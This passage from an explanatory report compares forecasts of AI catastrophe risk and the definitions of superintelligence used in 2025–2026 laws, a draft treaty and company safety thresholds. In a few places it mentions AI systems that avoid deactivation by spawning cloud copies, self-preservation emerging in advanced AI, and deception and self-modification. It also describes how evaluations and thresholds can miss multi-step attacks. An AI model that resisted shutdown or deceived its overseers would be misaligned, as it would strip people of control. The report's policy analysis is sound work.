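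These results suggest that people asked only about a rebellious superintelligence will give too little weight to coups and gradual disempowerment, while people who read a vivid account of each may give them too much. The 8 percent total for several routes could be too high for this second reason, because it is the sum of invented figures for dangers described one after another. But later experiments found that naming only unusual examples of a category can lower people's estimate for the whole category, so a list of far-fetched scenarios might make AI risk seem lower.

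A forecaster can check for consistency by estimating the total before listing the routes, then estimating each route and comparing their sum with the total. If the two differ, at least one estimate must change, but the check can't show whether the total or the sum is closer to the truth.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends also asking how strong the evidence is that the outcome will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers give a range. If the evidence for a takeover has a strength of 0.1 and the evidence against it 0.5, the lower limit, called belief, is 0.1, and the upper limit, called plausibility, is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The gap of 0.4 represents what is unknown. A single estimate of 20 percent doesn't show whether it rests on good evidence or almost none.

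### What sceptics and worried experts disagree about

If hidden assumptions caused most of the disagreement about AI risk, people should move closer to agreement when they carefully explain their views to one another. In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this with eleven people who were sceptical of AI risk and eleven who were worried about it. The sceptics were nine "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting contests, and two experts in relevant fields. The worried participants were all experts in relevant fields. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31.

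| | Median sceptic | Median worried participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| More than 60 percent of humans die within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Severe harm from AI within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. The institute traced it mainly to disagreement over four questions: how long AI will take to far surpass humans in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether it would still be hard for advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. None of these questions is about the meaning of a word. The two sides also had different worldviews. Sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and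 distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried participants thought first of the large animals that died out after humans arrived.

The choice of outcome mattered a great deal. For the main question, the institute counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a comfortable world in which AI held all the power would not have qualified. The two sides nearly agreed on the last question in the table, which spans a much longer period and covers extinction, a large fall in population and very low human well-being. The longer period probably explains much of the agreement, since they remained far apart on mass deaths before 2100.

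The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could operate on their own and avoid deactivation. They expected the answer to reduce the gap between the typical sceptic and the typical worried participant by only about 5 percent, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Even this question was ambiguous, because "avoiding deactivation" could mean renting space from several cloud companies so that a new copy starts whenever someone deletes the old one, or it could mean breaking into secure computing centres, which is far harder.

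An earlier tournament had a similar result. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI. The participants had four months and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning and found that concern about AI was associated with beliefs about its agency. Their views fell into two clusters, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. Thirty-seven percent agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 51 percent agreed that self-preservation would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Respondents who expected AIs to be tools were more likely to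 think that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe and that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. They also knew less about AI safety research, including instrumental convergence.

Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, so the percentages may not represent the whole profession. But the survey is still useful because it gave everyone the same definition of AGI, as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents disagreed about whether such AI would have goals, even though they were all considering the same level of ability.

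The most direct estimate of how much depends on definitions comes from Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*. They used several language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which features long interviews with scientists and company leaders. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for the points where two arguments made incompatible claims. In the version revised in September 2026, the root disagreements, which do not depend on any others, fell into these groups:

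| What the root disagreement was about | Share |
|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% |
| Values | 11.1% |
| Definitions | About 4% |

The figure for definitions is what remains after the other four. It suggests that agreeing on definitions would directly resolve very little of the dispute. But the figure may be too low, because speakers often leave their definitions unstated. The models had to infer about 40 percent of the definitions in these arguments, compared with 9 percent of the facts. Koçak and colleagues also recorded a disagreement only when two people made incompatible claims about the same thing. If one guest says superintelligence will seek power and another says it won't, the method would probably count a disagreement about causes, even if the first guest means an agent and the second means a very good adviser.

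Some of the disputes in the largest group are therefore about the assumptions people attach to the word. Like Drexler, several optimistic guests argued that AI has no evolved drive to dominate, or that intelligence and autonomy are separate. Twelve guests made the most common pessimistic argument, that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue its own goals at humanity's expense. A shared definition would make it clearer that these guests disagree about agency, but they would still need evidence to settle that disagreement.

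Speed matters in a similar way in the disagreement that Koçak and colleagues examine most closely, between LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects capabilities to arrive gradually enough for people to add safeguards along the way, and advances to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting lead. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving and eventually modify themselves, and thinks a single failure could be final. Koçak and colleagues found that four of the two men's other disagreements would disappear if they agreed on whether AI will advance slowly enough for safety measures to keep up.

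## How laws and company safety rules define the threshold

A forecaster can use "superintelligence" loosely and still give a useful estimate by stating exactly what it covers. Lawmakers have less freedom, because a company needs to know before it trains a model whether the finished system would be illegal. In 2025 and 2026, governments, campaigners and companies drew the line in very different places. Three imaginary systems help to show where each line falls:

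- The spam filter estimates how likely each email is to be junk and moves the worst ones to a folder.
- The hacking model breaks into computers better than any human and can do nothing else. Its developer used 5 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train it.
- The general agent does most office and research work, including hacking, about as well as a skilled professional. It can work alone for weeks, but the best humans still beat it at everything. Training it took 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

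### The order that renamed AI

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the only consultation the order cites is a poll of Trump's social media followers, in which 65 percent preferred "super intelligence" to "superior intelligence".

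The order renames AI but keeps the definition in an existing statute, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). That definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting a real or virtual environment "for a given set of human-defined objectives". A spam filter qualifies because it predicts which messages its owner would call junk and changes what appears in the inbox. An order Trump issued in January 2025, printed in the Federal Register (2025), used the same statute to define "artificial intelligence".

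The machine in the classic warnings would also meet the definition, but only because it *could* pursue objectives that humans set. The definition does not include goals that nobody gave the machine, which are the ones people fear.

Trump also uses the word in a much stronger sense, one that wouldn't include spam filters. A week before signing the order, he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). When the government promises to lead the world in SI, or to keep SI safe, listeners can't tell from the word which kind of system the promise covers.

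A better definition may follow. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft one for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the statutory definition of AI. The deadline passed on 28 November, and it is unclear whether Kratsios met it. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still gave the borrowed definition on 6 December. Wiley expects the draft to build on a speech in which Kratsios stressed economic growth, scientific discovery and national competitiveness, none of which implies a particular level of ability.

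California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded to Trump within days by ordering state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for a frontier language model near or past "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu's usage would at least restore the idea of a threshold, though he did not say where it is.

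Federal agencies have mostly complied, but Giella found both terms on their websites. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, and half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. Mixing the terms causes practical problems for companies that have to follow federal, state and international rules at once. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, points out that the order complicates their compliance programmes without changing the legal definitions. According to Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate.

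The same administration had adopted a far narrower definition in June. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that an earlier executive order created the category of a "covered frontier model", which depends on how well a model does in classified tests of its cyber capabilities. The category would presumably include the hacking model but not the spam filter. Outsiders can't check the exact threshold, but it at least separates dangerous systems from harmless ones.

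### The Sanders–Casar bill

Six days before Trump signed the renaming order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. The bill would punish anyone who builds it with up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Sanders was still campaigning for the bill in a Senate speech in December (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

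The bill defines superintelligence in two ways, and a system is illegal if it meets either definition. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes the first, which is based on ability. It covers a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in many different fields or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Journalists describe a higher threshold. Stan (2026) writes in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, and Cappelletti also writes of systems that exceed human ability.

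Whether the general agent is legal depends on whether a superintelligence must match humans or exceed them. The agent matches skilled people at a broad range of tasks, so it is a superintelligence under the sponsors' summary. If a superintelligence must exceed humans, the agent's status depends on which humans. It probably beats a randomly chosen adult at most professional work, but it never beats the best. Good and Bostrom both specified the best humans, and a court would also need to know which humans to use for the comparison.

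Matching humans broadly is also close to the usual meaning of AGI, which some people think already exists. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman was right, the sponsors' summary may already cover a product on sale, and the new federal agency they propose would have to supervise its destruction. The sponsors probably don't intend that, because the bill has a separate, temporary pause for the most advanced AI, which would make little sense if those systems were already permanently banned.

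Without the clause about easy modification, a company could train a model to refuse most kinds of work and argue that it no longer performs at a human level. The clause keeps such a model illegal, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. A model that never learned a subject because its developer filtered the training data would be harder to classify, since someone would have to decide how many hours of retraining count as "easily".

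The second definition is about power. It covers systems that could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or "undermining" the US government. This matches what people fear better than the first definition does, because it excludes a brilliant mathematical model that could not hurt anyone but includes a narrower system that could bring down a government. It depends on what a system can do, whatever the system's own goals, so it also covers an obedient system that a general could use in a coup.

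However, nobody can test for this capability directly, because the only conclusive test would be to cause the catastrophe. The result would also depend on what other people do. A hacking model that could cripple the government's computers this year might be unable to do so next year, after agencies had repaired them. Its legal status would then change even though the model had not. The word "undermining" is also vague. A good lawyer could argue that breaking into one department undermines the government, or that only the collapse of the state would count.

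Neither definition mentions independence, although it is the sponsors' main worry. Sanders asked, in an interview with Cappelletti, whether people want a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control". Shalev quotes Casar as wanting to prevent machines "that go beyond humans' ability to shut them down". The bill partly addresses this worry by also banning what Roll Call calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Taken literally, the list is too broad, because any chatbot that can bluff in a party game can deceive humans, and an agent that rewrites its own instructions after a failed task modifies its own functions.

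Another bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, defines artificial superintelligence by long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarises legislation. The autonomy condition narrows the definition to systems more like the machine in the classic warnings. It also means a company could avoid the definition by selling a superhuman system that stops every few hours to ask for permission. Those stops would make the system safer only if the person giving permission paid attention.

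All of these definitions apply to "a system", so they assume someone can tell where one system ends and another begins. A company could offer a thousand specialised services, each superhuman at one job, and argue that none performs at a human level across a broad range of tasks. The clause about easy modification might defeat this argument if the company could link the services in an afternoon.

### Counting operations

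Because ability is hard to measure in advance, the bill's temporary pause relies on something easier to count. Stan reports that it applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. A developer can estimate the figure before starting. For a typical language model, the number of operations is roughly

6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, so it would be just under the limit. Doubling the number of parameters would put it over.

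The operation count is a poor guide to what the finished model can do. The hacking model's count is a twentieth of the limit, so the pause would not stop its developer. The pause would also not cover a protein model like AlphaFold, which would suit a lawmaker who hopes for medical breakthroughs. The limit also weakens as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take only 10²⁴ in about two years.

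### The 2025 statement and the draft treaty

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can do so safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement gives no numerical threshold. According to the encyclopaedia article *Superintelligence ban*, the signatories included Richard Branson, Steve Wozniak, and the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

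The statement describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. This is nearly the definition used in this report, and it is much stricter than the one in the Sanders–Casar summary. A ban in these terms would allow both the general agent and the hacking model, and it would not affect most of the AI industry until quite late in AI development.

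Opponents of a ban on superintelligence argue that no precise threshold separates it from advanced AGI. The objection is fair, but many laws set a precise limit on something that changes gradually. Legislators set a blood alcohol limit for drivers, for example, even though no exact level makes a driver dangerous. Detecting a violation in time is a harder problem. A breathalyser can identify a drunk driver before a crash, but a company might discover that it has built a superintelligence only after training one, when it has already broken the law and perhaps lost control. To prevent development, a ban has to stop companies at some point before they reach superintelligence.

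In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a draft treaty that defines superintelligence as AI superhuman enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but its main prohibitions do not depend on anyone recognising such a system. Countries that joined would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ only under monitoring. Inspectors would have to monitor even some safety research, because the biology-filtering experiments of O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, which takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations per model.

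Inspectors would check compliance by keeping track of chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a model from 2022, would have to be in a declared facility. Suppose each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Sixteen of them would take

10²⁴ / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

or about five years, to reach the upper limit. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore cheat only very slowly, unless they found a much more efficient method. For that reason the treaty would also prohibit research that makes training more efficient. This is its weakest part in practice. Data centres use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide, but a researcher can work out a better training method on paper.

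The treaty is far more enforceable than the statement, but it would also block many more harmless systems. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, or 20 times the treaty's limit. Nobody now thinks GPT-4 could have destroyed humanity. MIRI accepts this drawback because it thinks nobody can reliably predict which training run would produce a lethal system. Someone who signed the statement because it targets only superintelligence could reasonably refuse to sign the treaty.

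### Company thresholds

AI companies' safety rules mostly avoid the word "superintelligence". They list particular dangerous capabilities, set a threshold for each, and require stronger safeguards when a model reaches it. These capabilities usually involve biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI research itself.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity against many well-protected systems that society depends on. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. The hacking model would reach this level, but the general agent probably would not.

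The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set one of its thresholds for AI research at the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". This threshold covers a general agent but not a specialized hacking model. It is well below superhuman ability because the concern is what many such models could do together. A company might run a hundred thousand copies of a model no better than a new employee.

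Such thresholds are more practical than a definition of superintelligence. Testers can set a model a hacking task and see whether it succeeds, without having to agree on whether the model is "really" intelligent. Knowing which dangerous capability a model has also helps developers choose a safeguard, such as tighter security for the weights or a filter on questions about viruses.

The weakness of company safety rules is that the company writes the list, does most of the testing and decides how to respond. A letter from the office of Senator Bernie Sanders accuses companies of betraying their promises. It quotes Meta's 2025 commitment that if a model reached its critical threshold and nobody could reduce the risk, "we will stop development", and a similar commitment from OpenAI to halt until strong safeguards were in place. A company can change whether a threshold triggers safeguards or a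 stop by editing a document.

### What a list leaves out

Lists of capabilities reflect their writers' judgement about which ones matter. In 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category, while Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. At most one of the two companies can have had the right list that year, unless their models differed a great deal.

Combinations are a more basic problem. Suppose a company fears an attack that has three steps: breaking into a bank's computers, talking an employee into approving a payment, and hiding the money. Its rules require extra safeguards if a model succeeds at any one step at least half the time. Two models take the tests:

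| | Break in | Persuade | Hide the money | All three | At least one success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.2% | 4% |
| Model B | 45% | 45% | 45% | 9% | 85% |

Only Model A crosses a threshold and gets the safeguards, although Model B is about 20 times as likely to succeed within 20 attempts. (This assumes that each attempt is independent and that the bank doesn't learn from the failures.) Testers could fix this by running the attack from start to finish, as the UK's AI Security Institute does with its simulated company networks, but they can do that only for attacks they have thought of.

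A list applied to one model at a time can also miss what several models can do together. A general agent that knows little about designing proteins might pass a biology safety test. If its user gives it access to a specialised protein model, the pair may fail the test, even if each would pass alone. The lists would also miss gradual disempowerment, because people can lose influence over society to systems that never reach a dangerous level of any capability.

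Applied to the three test systems, the rules give very different results:

| Rule | Spam filter | Hacking model | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming order, September 2026 | Super Intelligence | Super Intelligence | Super Intelligence |
| Cyber tests, June 2026 order | No | Probably covered | Depends on a classified threshold |
| Sanders–Casar, ability | No | No | Banned if matching humans is enough |
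| Sanders–Casar, power | No | Arguable | Arguable, especially with many copies |
| Sanders–Casar, pause at 10²⁵ operations | No | No | Paused |
| Future of Life Institute statement | No | No | No |
| MIRI's draft treaty | No | Allowed under monitoring | Training banned |
| OpenAI's Critical cyber level | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Anthropic's 2025 threshold for AI research | No | No | Yes |

Most rules written for superintelligence don't cover the hacking model or barely cover it, even though it could do serious damage immediately. This is a reason to keep capability thresholds even if a ban on superintelligence passes.

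### Whether the word serves the people who promote it

James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks that arguing over the threshold concedes too much. In *The Politics of Superintelligence* (2025), he argues that the idea of superintelligence works as a tool of power. If an all-powerful machine is coming, the companies building it look like the only ones who can manage it, and governments treat their growth as inevitable. Warnings of an apocalypse help the companies as much as promises of abundance do, since both advertise how powerful the product will be. Meanwhile, the public pays less attention to existing harms, such as surveillance and unfair automated decisions.

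The events of September 2026 fit this account rather well. Stanciuc reports that the published copy of the renaming order carries Trump's signature and those of six technology leaders, including Zuckerberg, Musk and Amodei. The order is close to pure promotion, because it gives every company's software the most impressive name available, at no cost and with no test to pass.

The account fits the campaign for a ban less well. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the Sanders–Casar bill, which calls for prison sentences and would end their employers' most ambitious projects. Their support is hard to explain as advertising. Hinton and many other signatories of the 2025 statement have no product to sell. Even if companies do gain from the idea of superintelligence, that doesn't show whether anyone can build it or whether it would be dangerous. Similarly, tobacco companies gained from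 the idea that filters made cigarettes safer, but researchers had to study the filters to find out that they mostly didn't.

Supporters of a ban can also reply that a campaign needs a short name for what it opposes, since few voters would protest against training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 shows that a simple name can work alongside a technical test. It bans "chemical weapons" and defines them broadly by purpose, so that nobody can evade the ban by inventing a new poison. Separate schedules list particular chemicals and the quantities that countries have to declare to inspectors.

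A law on superintelligence could copy that structure, with a broad ban on what people fear and an annually revised technical annex covering computing power and dangerous capabilities. But the comparison fails on an important point, verification, because an inspector can identify sarin by testing a sample in a laboratory, while nobody can yet examine a model's weights and determine what it would be able to do.
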